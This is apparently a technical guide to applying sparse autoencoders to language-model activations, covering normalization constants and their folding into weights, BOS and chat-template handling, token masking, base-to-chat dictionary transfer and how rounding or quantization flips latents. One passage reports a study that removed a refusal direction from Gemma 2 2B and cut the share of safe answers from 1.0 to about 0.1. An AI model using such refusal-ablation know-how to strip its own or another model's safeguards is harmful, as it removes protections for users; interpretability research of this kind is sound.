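f = JumpReLU_θ(W_enc(x_raw / C − b_dec) + b_enc)

x̂_raw = C(W_dec f + b_dec)

To get rid of the division, multiply everything inside the JumpReLU by C. The pre-activations become

W_enc x_raw + C b_enc − C W_enc b_dec

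If the thresholds grow by the same factor, the same latents stay active and each is C times as large. Lieberum and colleagues therefore define new biases and thresholds:

b′_enc = C b_enc − C W_enc b_dec

b′_dec = C b_dec

θ′ = Cθ

With these folded parameters, the user works on raw activations throughout:

f′ = JumpReLU_θ′(W_enc x_raw + b′_enc)

x̂_raw = W_dec f′ + b′_dec

The two matrices are unchanged. Since f′ = Cf, the last line equals C(W_dec f + b_dec), which is the same reconstruction as before. The paper uses the symbol f for both versions, although they differ by a factor of C. The latent values a user gets from Gemma Scope are in raw units, so their scale varies across layers with that of the activations. A cut-off such as "above 5" is therefore not comparable between layers.

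The same steps work for ReLU, where the threshold is zero, and for TopK, because multiplying all pre-activations by C leaves their order unchanged. If a trainer stores log-thresholds, folding adds log C to each one. Per-token normalization can't be folded because its divisor changes with every activation.

Trainers can also fold in the constant by dividing W_enc by C and multiplying W_dec and b_dec by C. This leaves the encoder bias and thresholds unchanged and keeps the latents in scaled units. Recent versions of SAELens do this when training ends and set the option to "none" in the saved configuration. If the trainer held the decoder columns at length one, they all have length C after folding, so a user who finds every column at length 37 can infer that C was 37 and that the file already contains it.

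Anthropic's recipe has another rescaling step that is easy to confuse with this one. Unlike Gemma Scope, it lets the lengths of the decoder columns vary during training. After training, Anthropic multiplies each latent's encoder row and bias by the length of its decoder column, then divides the column by that length, which leaves the reconstruction unchanged. If the columns in a file have many different lengths, the trainer probably skipped this step, and the user should do it before comparing latents.

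### A worked example

Take an SAE with two-number activations and three latents. The trainer used C = 50 and arrived at these parameters:

- decoder bias b_dec = (0.1, 0)
- encoder rows (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, −0.8)
- encoder bias b_enc = (−0.3, −0.1, 0.5)
- a threshold of 0.3 for every latent

The provider returns x_raw = (30, 40). Dividing by 50 gives (0.6, 0.8), and subtracting the decoder bias gives (0.5, 0.8). The dot products with the three rows are 0.5, 0.8 and −0.34. Adding the encoder bias gives pre-activations of 0.2, 0.7 and 0.16. Only the second passes the threshold, so f = (0, 0.7, 0), or (0, 35, 0) in raw units.

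Folding the parameters requires W_enc b_dec, which is (0.1, 0, 0.06). The new bias is b′_enc = 50 × (−0.4, −0.1, 0.44) = (−20, −5, 22), and every threshold becomes 15. The raw activation has dot products of 30, 40 and −14 with the encoder rows. Adding the new bias gives 10, 35 and 8, so again only the second latent exceeds its threshold.

The table adds the two ways of getting it wrong.

| Input | Parameters | Pre-activations | Threshold | Output |
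|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaled | Original | 0.2, 0.7, 0.16 | 0.3 | (0, 0.7, 0), or (0, 35, 0) in raw units |
| Raw | Folded | 10, 35, 8 | 15 | (0, 35, 0) |
| Raw | Original | 29.6, 39.9, −13.56 | 0.3 | (29.6, 39.9, 0) |
| Scaled | Folded | −19.4, −4.2, 21.72 | 15 | (0, 0, 21.72) |

With raw input and original parameters, the first latent fires when it shouldn't. The biases and thresholds are so small relative to the activation that they have little effect, so a latent is active whenever its encoder row points even slightly in the same direction as the activation. In a dictionary of 16,384 latents, thousands could be active per token. The latents that should be active are among them, often with the largest values, so a list of the top ten can look fine.

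Using scaled input with folded parameters is worse, because the output barely depends on the text. An activation of length 1 can move each pre-activation by at most 1, while the biases are −20, −5 and 22. The third latent is therefore between 21 and 23 for every token, and the other two never fire. A user can detect this by encoding two unrelated texts and checking whether the same latents fire with almost the same values.

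The first mistake is harder to notice with a TopK dictionary. With K = 1, raw input and original parameters still select the correct latent, the second, but its value is 39.9 instead of 0.7. L0 stays at K, as it does with a wrong site. If the biases are small, even the reconstruction may look reasonable, because multiplying the input of a TopK encoder without biases by 50 also multiplies its output by 50.

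### Which releases need scaling by the user

Gemma Scope's SAEs need no normalization constant. For the transcoders, Lieberum and colleagues divided both the input and the target by √n, which is 48 for Gemma 2 2B. They describe the training as identical to that of the MLP SAEs except for the initialisation and the missing decoder-bias subtraction, so they presumably folded this constant into the weights too. A user can check this by encoding the same inputs scaled to length 48 and to length 1 and comparing the errors.

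The OLMo 3 release by dams2005, *Olmo 3 7B Think SAEs*, has dictionaries for unmodified activations in folders ending in "raw" and dictionaries that need per-token normalization in folders ending in "layernorm". SAELens applies this normalization when it runs the SAE. At layer 15, two dictionaries of the same width and K differ only in whether they use normalization, and their errors are almost equal (0.303 raw, 0.305 normalized). Someone who loads the layernorm weights into their own encoder has to normalize the activations first and undo the normalization after decoding.

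For other SAELens dictionaries, the configuration file usually shows whether activations need scaling. If it contains "none", the user should encode raw activations. If it contains "expected_average_only_in", the file probably comes from an older version or from the middle of a training run, and the user needs the constant. An older version of SAELens kept the constant outside the SAE, in the object that feeds activations to the trainer. The constant starts at 1, and a separate step estimates the real value, by default over 1,000 batches. Someone who skips this step gets unscaled activations without any error message. Even after the estimate, the function that returns activations for a given batch of tokens leaves them unscaled, because only the training buffer applies the constant. A changelog entry reproduced by Safety CLI records a later fix that saves the constant with each checkpoint.

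Goodfire doesn't give the normalization constant for its Llama 3.3 70B SAE. If Goodfire never scaled the activations, or scaled them and then folded the constant into the SAE's weights, the user should encode raw activations. Otherwise, the user has to multiply the activations by about 90.5 and divide by the average activation norm in Goodfire's training data.

A search like the one for an undocumented site can distinguish these cases. The user encodes one sample of chat text with log-spaced divisors, including 1, and again looks for the lowest FVU and an L0 near 121. If the two criteria favor different divisors, something else is wrong, such as the layer or a missing decoder-bias subtraction. The reconstruction and the activation must be in the same units when the user computes FVU. It is easy to divide before encoding and forget to multiply after decoding, which produces a huge error that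 can be mistaken for a fault in the dictionary.

### Estimating a constant on other text

A user who knows the convention but not the constant can estimate the constant from the returned activations. The estimate will rarely equal the trainer's constant, because the trainer averaged over different text, perhaps web pages instead of chats, and probably over far more of it. The trainer may also have left out special tokens, whose norms can be much larger than those of other tokens. A single token of norm 3,000 among 99 tokens of norm 50 raises the average norm from 50 to 79.5, and the root mean square norm, which Gemma Scope uses, from 50 to about 304.

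In the worked example, an estimate of 60 instead of 50 still leaves only the second latent active. With an estimate of 40, the scaled activation is (0.75, 1), the first pre-activation rises to 0.35, and the first latent fires when it shouldn't. Any estimate below about 42.9 has this effect. Small errors in the constant mostly affect latents near their thresholds, and a large dictionary always has some of these.

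A normalization constant estimated from the user's own text may be the wrong one to use, even if the estimate is perfect. Lieberum and colleagues applied SAEs trained on the base version of Gemma 2 9B to responses written by the chat version, rescaling the chat activations to have the same expected norm as the base model's. L0 fell, but the trade-off between L0 and reconstruction error became very slightly worse, and they found no evidence that rescaling helps. If chat text does produce activations with larger norms, the difference may carry information that the SAE can use. A user who has the trainer's constant should therefore keep it for every kind of text.

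Some researchers deliberately run an SAE on activations at a different scale from those it was trained on. In *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders*, Bogdanov and Huang (2026) trained TopK SAEs on z-scored activations from models solving the same maths problems in six languages. To test whether latents were interchangeable between languages, they swapped latent values and measured how much the model's next-token prediction changed. For this step they encoded activations without z-scoring, because the edited vector had to go back into the model at its original scale.

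They then repeated the test at six layers, z-scoring the activations before encoding and undoing it after decoding. For the ordinary SAE at layer 29 of Qwen3 4B, the change per swapped latent rose from 0.0087 to 0.0539. At three of the six layers, z-scoring changed whether their new kind of SAE beat the ordinary one. They write that the new SAE won at four layers under each convention, but the values they list give four wins without z-scoring and five with it. The results for the two Qwen models held either way, and they treat the exact verdicts at many other layers as dependent on the convention. Encoding activations in the space used for training and converting back after decoding avoids the problem.

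### How scale shapes the latents

The scale used in training also affects which latents a dictionary learns. An ordinary encoder scores latents by dot products, so doubling an activation's norm doubles every score. Dividing all activations by one constant doesn't change this, because tokens with larger-norm activations still get higher scores.

Naihin and Stambler (2026), in *Size Doesn't Matter*, argue that this wastes much of the dictionary. Most current models apply an RMSNorm before each attention and MLP part, so those parts mostly respond to the direction of the residual stream. When the authors swapped the directions of random pairs of activations, the model's predictions changed 219 times as much as when they swapped the norms. Their encoder therefore replaces the dot product with

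score = e^b ‖x − b_dec‖^a cos(x − b_dec, w) + b_enc

where w is the latent's encoder row, and a and b are learned numbers. With a = 0 only the direction counts, and with a = 1 the score is an ordinary dot product up to a constant factor. Training could choose either. On layer 18 of Qwen3 8B, with 65,536 latents and 500 million tokens, it settled on an a of about 0.26. When each latent had its own a, the average was about 0.08 and none exceeded 0.5.

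Both kinds of SAE explained about 77% of the variance. When the single latent that best predicted a labelled concept, such as the language of a text, was chosen for each of eight datasets, average accuracy was 0.667 for the ordinary SAE and 0.813 for the version with a separate *a* for each latent. Of the ordinary SAE's 64,450 working latents, 55,789 had no counterpart in the cosine dictionary, and 86% of their activations fell on the quarter of tokens with the largest norms. The paper concludes that these latents mainly detect norm.

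That may go too far, since a language model rated only about a fifth of the latents in each dictionary as interpretable. The ordinary SAE did better on sentiment, the gain on Gemma 2 2B was only 3.4 percentage points, and the advantage disappeared in deep layers of models with LayerNorm. Naihin and Stambler used BatchTopK for the main result and found smaller gains with TopK. They didn't test JumpReLU, which Gemma Scope uses, so the result may not apply to Gemma Scope.

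A user can't run a cosine-scored dictionary through an ordinary encoder, and the folding formulas also differ. Folding in the constant C changes b to b − a log C and multiplies b_dec and W_dec by C. Forgetting the constant distorts the scores less than it would with an ordinary encoder. With a = 0.26 and a small decoder bias, activations 50 times too long multiply the cosine part of the score by only about 2.8.

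Scaling some directions more than others has a stronger effect than scaling them all by a single constant. In *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery*, Xiao and Wilson (2026) studied this at the readout, the final matrix, which turns activations into a score for each possible output and stretches some directions more than others. If the readout stretches one direction by 100 and another by 1, the same error counts 10,000 times as much in the first, and an SAE trained on the output scores will concentrate on that direction. Xiao and Wilson trained SAEs on the scores and on the same information with the stretching removed.

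The first experiment used artificial data built from 16 known directions, so that the learned directions could be compared with the true ones. This data was sparse in the unstretched space. With a ratio of 100 between the largest and smallest stretch, the average cosine similarity was 0.506 for SAEs trained on the scores and 0.913 with the stretching removed. In a separate experiment on data that was sparse in the stretched space, the order reversed, with 0.836 for the scores and 0.482 without the stretching. The best scale is therefore the one in which the data is sparse, and nobody knows in advance which one that is for a real model.

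On three small language models, removing the stretching improved the reconstruction of the unstretched activations in all 18 comparisons, while training on the scores improved the reconstruction of the scores in 17. In every comparison, ordinary SAEs trained on the raw final activations had an explained variance within 0.0124 of the unstretched version's. Z-scoring, which divides each coordinate by its standard deviation, did worse. In one comparison on SmolLM2 360M, explained variance was 0.640 with the stretching removed, 0.639 on raw activations and 0.477 with z-scoring. All these SAEs had the same limited training, and in a separate test with only six output labels, longer training shrank the gap between the stretched and unstretched versions from 0.0198 to 0.0016.

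Xiao and Wilson also tried correcting the training loss for the stretching while leaving the encoder's input stretched, which recovered less than half of the lost similarity. They recovered all of it when they also undid the stretching before the encoder and restored it after the decoder. Someone using a dictionary trained on z-scored activations likewise has to z-score activations before encoding them and reverse the z-scoring on the reconstruction. This gives the latents the trainer intended, but not the ones that training on raw activations would have produced.

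## Reproducing the tokens and the prompt format

Even with the right tensor at the right scale, the latents will be wrong if the model processed different tokens from the ones the user expects. In an ordinary left-to-right language model, an activation depends on every earlier token but not on later ones. Adding, removing or changing an earlier token changes what attention adds to the residual stream, and every later layer builds on the result.

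### BOS tokens, chat templates and hidden system prompts

The tokenizers of Llama and Gemma models put a BOS token at the beginning of every sequence. It carries no information about the text, but many attention heads give it most of their weight when the other tokens are of little use to them. Suppose a head in the first layer gives BOS a weight of 0.7 and two words weights of 0.2 and 0.1, and the vector for BOS is close to zero. The head's output is a weighted average, so it is about 0.2v_1 + 0.1v_2, where v_1 and v_2 are the vectors for the two words. Without BOS, the remaining weights must still sum to one, so they become 0.67 and 0.33, and the output's norm is more than three times as large. In later layers, the first ordinary word often receives the attention that BOS would have received and develops the very large norm that BOS would have had.

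Including two BOS tokens is also a common mistake. A chat template is the pattern of special tokens and headers that a chat model expects around each message. Some templates already include BOS, so if the software fills in the template as text and then tokenizes it with default settings, the tokenizer adds a second one.

A question sent as plain text gives different activations from the same question sent through the chat template. Templates can also add text that the caller didn't write. Meta's template for Llama 3.3 inserts a system header with a knowledge cut-off date and a current date, even when there is no system message. If a server fills in the real date, the same request can produce slightly different activations on different days.

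A provider may also add an undisclosed system prompt. If that prompt includes an instruction to avoid medical advice, latents for medicine or refusal may be active on a harmless question about cooking, and the user will wrongly attribute them to the question.

Some differences between the user's tokens and the provider's are easy to detect. No token comes before BOS, so the activation at BOS should be the same for every request, apart from rounding. If the first returned vector differs between two unrelated texts, the model ran without BOS or the provider removed the start of the sequence. A reported prompt token count higher than the user's count suggests hidden text.

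A stronger test needs activations from an early layer. The user runs the embedding step and the first block locally on the tokens the provider claims to have used, then compares the result with entry 1 of hidden_states. A hidden prefix should already change the first block's output. For Llama 3.3 70B, the embedding and first block take up about 3.8 GB.

### Matching latents to tokens and characters

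The provider should return the token IDs with the activations, one ID per vector, including special tokens and padding. Users who tokenize the text themselves can easily end up with a different list of IDs. In one SAELens example, a function returns the token IDs together with the latents.

Suppose the text is "The bank raised rates" and a latent responds to the names of institutions. The provider runs the model with a BOS token and returns five vectors. The user tokenizes the text without BOS, gets four tokens, and pairs the two lists in order.

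| Vector | Token the model read | Characters | Latent value | Token the user pairs with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | BOS | none | masked | The |
| 1 | The | 0–3 | 0 | bank |
| 2 | bank | 3–8 | 6.0 | raised |
| 3 | raised | 8–15 | 1.5 | rates |
| 4 | rates | 15–21 | 0 | none |

The latent appears to respond most strongly to "raised". This error is hard to spot because information about a word often carries over to the next few tokens, so a latent that is active one token late looks plausible. The opposite error, where the provider drops BOS and the user keeps it, is easier to notice because the latent would appear active on "The", before the model has read "bank".

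The character ranges in the table include the space before each word, because many tokenizers attach it to the word. Hugging Face's fast tokenizers can return these ranges. This is safer than decoding each token separately and searching for it in the text, because an emoji or a rare character may take up several tokens that are unreadable on their own. To get one value per word, the user can take the largest value among the tokens that overlap that word.

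When a model generates text, it samples each new token from the activations at the previous position, and computes activations for the new token only if it generates another. A prompt of n tokens and a response of m tokens therefore usually give n + m − 1 activations, with none for the last token. The user also needs the IDs of the generated tokens, because tokenizing the finished response again can produce different tokens. Some chat templates for reasoning models remove the reasoning from earlier turns, so the visible conversation may not match the model's input.

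### Masking the tokens that trainers left out

Lieberum and colleagues discarded the activations of BOS, end-of-sequence and padding tokens when they trained the Gemma Scope SAEs. He, Shu and colleagues (2024) made similar choices for the 256 *Llama Scope* SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B. They put BOS at the start of every document but did not train on its activations or those of the end-of-text token. A user should likewise keep BOS in the input, so that the model processes it as usual, and mask its latents afterwards.

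Excluded tokens are masked because the training loss averages only over the tokens the trainer kept, so training never required the autoencoder to reconstruct the activations of excluded tokens. These activations may also have very large norms, which can activate thousands of latents at once, just as a missing normalization constant can.

One such token can distort an average. Suppose a prompt has 50 tokens, with 80 active latents on each of the 49 ordinary tokens and 5,000 on BOS. L0 is then (49 × 80 + 5,000) / 50, or about 178, and a user who expected 80 might suspect that the layer or scale is wrong. FVU is even more sensitive because it uses squared errors. L0, FVU, the mean activation used in FVU, and any list of the most active latents should therefore omit the excluded tokens.

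The NNsight example in the SAELens guide skips position 0 when it averages L0, while the Hugging Face example in the same guide prints the number of active latents for every token, including BOS. Skipping position 0 works for a single Gemma prompt but not for a left-padded batch, where BOS comes later, so masking by token ID is safer. Qwen models normally have no BOS token, but their first ordinary token can have an unusually large norm, and in some other models the first newline can too. Printing the norm at each position will reveal these cases.

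Chat dictionaries may exclude further tokens from training. For the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, Lieberum and colleagues used the same kind of documents as for the base model, with Gemma's user prefix before each one and its response prefix after it. They trained on every position except the user prefix, because its tokens have much larger norms and are the same in every document. The user prefix is a turn-opening marker, the word "user" and a newline. A user of these dictionaries should mask it in every turn, including later ones, since the training documents had it only at the start.

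Masking the whole template would remove too much. Researchers often look at the tokens just before a response for signs of what the model is about to do, and the Gemma Scope chat dictionaries were trained on the response prefix.

### Short prompts and long contexts

Reconstruction quality also depends on a token's position in the text. Lieberum and colleagues measured this at the middle layer of Gemma 2 9B, using dictionaries with about 131,000 latents. The error was close to zero at the start and rose steeply over the first few tokens. For the residual stream, it kept rising and gradually levelled off. For attention outputs, it was essentially flat after 100 tokens, while for MLP outputs it peaked at around the tenth token and then fell slightly. Delta loss was too noisy to show a clear pattern, but it also seemed slightly lower for the first few tokens.

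A likely reason is that early activations vary less. The activation of the second token after BOS depends on only two tokens besides BOS, and many such pairs occur in the billions of tokens used to train the dictionary. After several hundred tokens, the activation can also contain information about the topic, the speaker and earlier events.

A low error on a ten-word prompt is therefore weak evidence that the user has set up the SAE correctly. Published figures for Gemma Scope are averages over sequences of 1,024 tokens, so a fair comparison needs texts of about that length. If the user has only short prompts, the reference values should come from the same positions in longer texts.

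Long contexts create the opposite problem. He et al. trained their dictionaries on documents cut to 1,024 tokens, then tested them on 166 documents of 8,192 tokens. In the last 1,024 tokens, the reconstruction error was 12% higher than on the training data, and L0 rose from 50 to 55. This loss is modest, and some of it may come from the different text in the long documents. He et al. report that the error levels off at around 8,192 tokens, but their test also ends there, so the result is weak evidence about a conversation of 100,000 tokens.

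SAELens stores the training length as context_size in a dictionary's metadata. If a conversation is longer than that, it's better to run it in full and calculate FVU separately for different ranges of positions. Cutting it into pieces of the training length changes the activations, because each piece after the first loses the earlier text.

### Using a base-model dictionary on a chat model

Most large sets of dictionaries are trained on activations from base models, which have only learned to predict text, but people mostly want to study chat models. A chat model is a base model that has been trained further, so its activations are the same size and a dictionary trained on the base model also runs on them.

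A dictionary trained on a base model usually reconstructs the chat model's activations well. In Mistral 7B, the base model's dictionary explained 60.9% of the variance in the chat model's activations, compared with 69.2% for a dictionary trained on the chat model. The delta losses were almost equal, at 0.10 and 0.08. These figures exclude tokens with extreme norms, which the base model's dictionary reconstructed badly. Transfer failed on the first Gemma 2B, whose weights had changed unusually much in chat training.

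Lieberum and colleagues found a similar pattern in Gemma 2 9B. They had the chat model write 1,024 responses and reconstructed its activations with both the base and chat dictionaries. The base dictionaries raised the loss by almost as little as the chat dictionaries did, but the gap in FVU was larger. They suggest that chat training mostly changes how strongly the model uses existing features and adds some new ones that matter little for predicting the next token. A dictionary that missed the new features would have a higher FVU without raising the loss much. Someone studying behaviour specific to the chat model could be looking for these features, and a low delta loss is not enough to show that a base dictionary captures them.

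Delta loss can also be misleading on user prompts, where inserting the base dictionary sometimes lowered the chat model's loss. Lieberum and colleagues attribute this to chat training, which does not teach the model to predict what users write. A dictionary can therefore lower the loss on these prompts without reconstructing the model's activations well.

He and colleagues ran their base dictionaries on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with real chats and found no significant rise in delta loss or L0, except at the last layer. *DLM-Scope* (2026) found that base and chat dictionaries worked almost equally well on the chat version of Dream 7B at every tested layer except the deepest. Dream 7B is a diffusion language model, which fills in masked tokens across a text instead of writing from left to right. A base dictionary is riskier in the last layers because they feed most directly into the model's choice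 of words, which chat training is meant to change.

*Feature Drift* (Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues, 2026) compared six pairs of base and chat models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, and found that chat text caused more of the loss in quality than the change in weights. Running the base model on chats instead of web text raised the FVU of base dictionaries by about 5%, and switching to the chat model added another 2–3%. Qwen2.5 showed little loss at either step, perhaps because its base models had already seen many conversations.

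Good reconstruction does not mean that the same latents are active. Galichin and colleagues ran the same text through both versions of each model and selected the tokens whose two activations had a cosine similarity below 0.9, about 13–17% of the total. For these tokens, they divided the number of latents active in both versions by the number active in either, and got 0.1 to 0.5. Each token had 100 active latents in each version, so only about 18 to 67 were shared.

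In their study of refusals in Gemma 2 2B, they picked the 64 latents that responded most to harmful requests compared with harmless ones, once using base-model activations and once using chat-model activations. Only five latents were in both sets. They used each set to approximate the direction behind refusals, then removed that direction from the chat model. The share of safe answers fell from 1.0 to about 0.1 with the chat-model set, but only to about 0.7 with the base-model set. A base dictionary can be useful for a chat model, but the user should choose the latents using the chat model's activations.

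For Gemma Scope 2, Google started each chat dictionary from the matching base dictionary and trained it further on conversations, with user prompts from two public collections and responses from the Gemma models. The further training accounts for both the chat model's weights and conversational text, and starting from the base dictionary makes a latent easier to compare with its base counterpart. The earlier Gemma Scope chat dictionaries were trained on the chat model's activations with its template, but the text between the template's markers came only from ordinary documents.

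A dictionary's name does not always show this difference. *SAE as a Crystal Ball* (2026) uses dictionaries trained on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, for the chat versions of Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B. Such a dictionary matches the chat model's weights but may still do worse on conversations.

### Fine-tuned and reasoning models

A provider may serve a model that it or a customer has fine-tuned on a small dataset. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (Chopra, 2026) tested how much this changes the latents. Chopra fine-tuned the chat version of Gemma 3 1B separately on four tasks and encoded each fine-tuned model's activations with Google's dictionaries for the original chat model. After training on 2,000 examples of judging whether one sentence follows from another, the cosine similarity to the original model at layer 22 was 0.960 for the activations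 but only 0.557 for the latents. At layer 7, it was 0.996 for the activations and 0.874 for the latents.

Two activations of equal length with a cosine similarity of 0.960 still differ by a vector about 28% as long as either one. The squared length of that difference is 2 × (1 − 0.960) = 0.08 times the squared length of either activation. Some of the fall to 0.557 may also come from latents near their thresholds rather than from a change in what the model represents. Adding random noise of the same size as the difference to the original activations would show how much.

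Chopra's formula for the encoder also subtracts the decoder bias, which Google had already folded into the encoder bias. If the code does the same, the latents are somewhat wrong both before and after fine-tuning. The result is still a good reason to ask a provider whether it has fine-tuned the model, since similar activations do not guarantee similar latents.

Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, may change fewer latents. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (Du, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tracks Qwen2.5 1.5B Instruct through 13 checkpoints of training on maths problems. Most of the change at layer 27 was in about ten latents, many of them for formatting such as paragraph breaks. The largest change in a latent's average value rose from 0.013 at layer 6 to 0.060 at layer 27. But Du and colleagues trained their dictionary on activations from all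 the checkpoints together, so the experiment does not show how well a dictionary for the original model would have worked on later checkpoints. They also describe training it only on the last token of each prompt, although they later use it to interpret generated tokens.

For models that write long reasoning before answering, developers have mostly trained new dictionaries instead of testing old ones. Neuronpedia's *DeepSeek-R1-Dist-Llama-8B* (2025) lists a separate set of dictionaries by OpenMOSS, the group behind Llama Scope, for a reasoning model built on Llama 3.1 8B. Goodfire's *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model* introduces dictionaries for the full DeepSeek R1 and describes that model as qualitatively different from non-reasoning ones. This description is an early impression, not a measurement of how well existing dictionaries transfer. *Thinking vs. NoThinking* (2026) trains separate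 dictionaries for responses with and without written reasoning.

A user could easily send the wrong activations to Goodfire's dictionary for Llama 3.3 70B. DeepSeek fine-tuned that model to make DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, whose activation vectors are also 8,192 numbers long, so the code would run without an error. A dictionary may also fit poorly because of the text it was trained on. According to Alibaba Cloud, Qwen-Scope's dictionaries for seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models were trained on 0.5 billion tokens of pretraining data, which may contain little of the reasoning those models now write. In both cases the user should calculate FVU and L0 separately for the prompt, the reasoning and the final answer, because an average can hide a poor fit in one of them.

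## Matching numerical precision and the served weights

Even when a provider runs the right tokens through the right model and returns the right tensor, the activations can differ slightly from those the SAE's trainer would have computed, because different setups round numbers differently. Rounding can reduce precision in four places: the model's weights, the arithmetic that produces the activations, the format in which the provider sends them, and the user's own SAE computation. The user controls only the last and has to ask the provider about the others.

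### Number formats

A floating-point number has a sign, an exponent that sets its approximate size, and a mantissa that holds its leading binary digits. More mantissa bits mean smaller steps between neighbouring values. The steps double at every power of two, so large numbers have larger rounding errors.

| Format | Bytes | Mantissa bits | Largest value | Step between 32 and 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
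| float32 | 4 | 23 | about 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 0.000004 |
| float16 | 2 | 10 | 65,504 | 0.03125 |
| bfloat16 | 2 | 7 | about 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 0.25 |

Rounding to bfloat16 can change a number by up to about 0.4%. A residual-stream entry near 3,000 moves in steps of 16.

float16 is eight times finer, but some models exceed its range. When Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, ran Gemma 3 4B in float16, every activation recorded from the middle of the network onward came out as NaN ("not a number"). A provider that computes in bfloat16 and converts to float16 for sending could similarly turn the largest entries into infinities.

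Many providers quantize the weights, compressing them further to 8-bit or 4-bit integers. In the simplest scheme, round-to-nearest, each output channel of a weight matrix gets a scale equal to its largest absolute weight divided by the largest available integer. If the largest weight is 0.7, the 4-bit scale is 0.7/7 = 0.1, and a weight of 0.234 becomes the integer 2, which represents 0.2. With 8 bits, the scale is 0.7/127, and the same weight is represented as about 0.2315. At 4 bits, the weights of Llama 3.3 70B take up about 35 GB instead of 140 GB.

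A quantized model often still does its arithmetic in a 16-bit format, so its activations look like ordinary bfloat16 numbers. A model with bfloat16 weights can also do its arithmetic in float32. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li et al., 2025) introduced LayerCast, which does this with 34% less memory than using float32 throughout. A user therefore needs to ask about the weights and the arithmetic separately.

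Activations can be sent without losing precision. One activation from Llama 3.3 70B takes about 33 kB in float32 and half that in a 16-bit format, and converting bfloat16 to float32 is exact. But the conversion doesn't restore digits already lost in rounding to bfloat16. If every number in a float32 file ends in 16 zero bits, the values were stored in bfloat16 at some point. Thirteen zero bits suggest float16.

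### How rounding switches latents on and off

Suppose a JumpReLU latent has a threshold of 35.0 and a pre-activation of 35.1. In float32 the latent outputs 35.1. Bfloat16 rounds the pre-activation to 35.0, the nearest value it can represent. JumpReLU keeps only values strictly above the threshold, so this rounding error of 0.1 changes the latent's output from 35.1 to 0.

Rounding the threshold can have the opposite effect. A threshold of 35.1 becomes 35.0, so a pre-activation of 35.05 passes when it shouldn't. Exact ties between a pre-activation and its threshold are very rare in float32 but common in bfloat16, so in bfloat16 it also matters whether the code tests for "greater than" or "greater than or equal to".

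An error in the activation can have the same effect, even if the SAE runs in float32. If the activation x changes by a vector δ, the pre-activation of a latent with encoder row w changes by w · δ, which is at most ‖w‖‖δ‖. A 1% change to an activation of norm 200 has length 2, so it could change the pre-activation of a latent with a unit-norm encoder row by up to 2. If δ pointed in a random direction in 2,304 dimensions, the typical change would be only 2/√2,304, or about 0.04. Real errors probably cause changes between these two values. Khatri found that rounding errors are largest along the directions in which the activations vary most, and many latents point along such directions.

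In a TopK dictionary, the K-th largest pre-activation acts as the threshold. With K = 2 and pre-activations of 7.3, 5.13 and 5.12, the first two latents are active in float32. Between 4 and 8, bfloat16 values are 0.03125 apart, so 5.13 and 5.12 both round to 5.125, and which of the two latents is active depends on how the software breaks ties. If the third latent replaces the second, two latents change but L0 stays the same. A latent can even switch off when its own pre-activation hasn't changed, because another latent's pre-activation has risen above it.

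Replacing TopK with a fixed threshold would remove the competition, but *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) found that, for dictionaries trained with TopK, a fixed threshold did as well as TopK only below the training L0 and did worse above it. A dictionary trained with TopK should therefore keep it.

BatchTopK dictionaries do need a fixed threshold, because under the training rule a token's latents depend on the rest of its batch. A user who encodes one token at a time with that rule gets ordinary TopK instead. In *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024) take the smallest positive latent value in each of a number of batches and average these minima:

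θ = average over batches of the smallest positive latent value

The dictionary then runs as a JumpReLU with this one threshold, θ, for all latents. If a release lacks θ, the user can estimate it in the same way from returned activations. The batches should be large (the paper trained with 4,096 tokens per batch), and the text should resemble the training text. The user then has to keep the same estimate for every later run, because changing θ could itself cause differences between runs.

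### Compressed models and what averages miss

Lower precision often looks harmless when results are averaged. Lieberum and colleagues trained Gemma Scope in float32, then converted both the SAEs and the language model to bfloat16. The curve relating L0 to delta loss hardly changed.

That is reassuring about the dictionary as a whole, but it is weak evidence about any one latent. Their standard evaluation covers 2,048 sequences of 1,024 tokens, or about 2.1 million tokens. A latent that should be active on one token in 10,000 would appear about 210 times. If rounding switched it off every time and raised the loss by 0.5 on each of those tokens, the average loss would rise by 0.00005, too little to see on such a curve. L0 can also stay the same if flips in opposite directions cancel out.

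*Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization* (Duan, 2026) measured how quantization affects individual latents. It tested Pythia 70M, a small research model, and Gemma 2 2B, using a public residual-stream SAE for each. The Pythia SAE was for layer 4, and the Gemma SAE was the 16,384-latent Gemma Scope dictionary for layer 12. Duan rounded the attention and MLP weights to between 8 and 4 bits and left the embeddings, norms and SAE unchanged. Duan then ran the original and rounded models on the same Wikipedia text, using about 200,000 tokens for Pythia and 500,000 for Gemma.

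Duan calculated the correlation between each latent's values in the two models across all tokens. A latent "survived" if the correlation was above 0.9, was "degraded" if it was between 0.5 and 0.9, and was "damaged" if it was below 0.5. The table also gives the change in perplexity, which is the exponential of the average prediction loss, so lower perplexity is better.

| Weights | Pythia 70M, survived | Pythia 70M, perplexity | Gemma 2 2B, survived | Gemma 2 2B, perplexity |
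|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit | 98.3% | +1.0% | 99.1% | +2.6% |
| 7-bit | 86.3% | +2.3% | 81.3% | −5.6% |
| 6-bit | 62.4% | +14.7% | 51.3% | +4.0% |
| 5-bit | 38.0% | +71.2% | 27.7% | +17.7% |
| 4-bit | 14.5% | +371.1% | 12.4% | +46.1% |

With 7-bit weights, Gemma's perplexity improved, but almost a fifth of its latents degraded. When Duan repeated the perplexity test with longer context, 6-bit weights also improved perplexity, by 3.5%, although only about half the latents had survived. None of the latents were damaged in Duan's sense at 6 bits, so their values still loosely followed the originals. At 4 bits, more than half were damaged.

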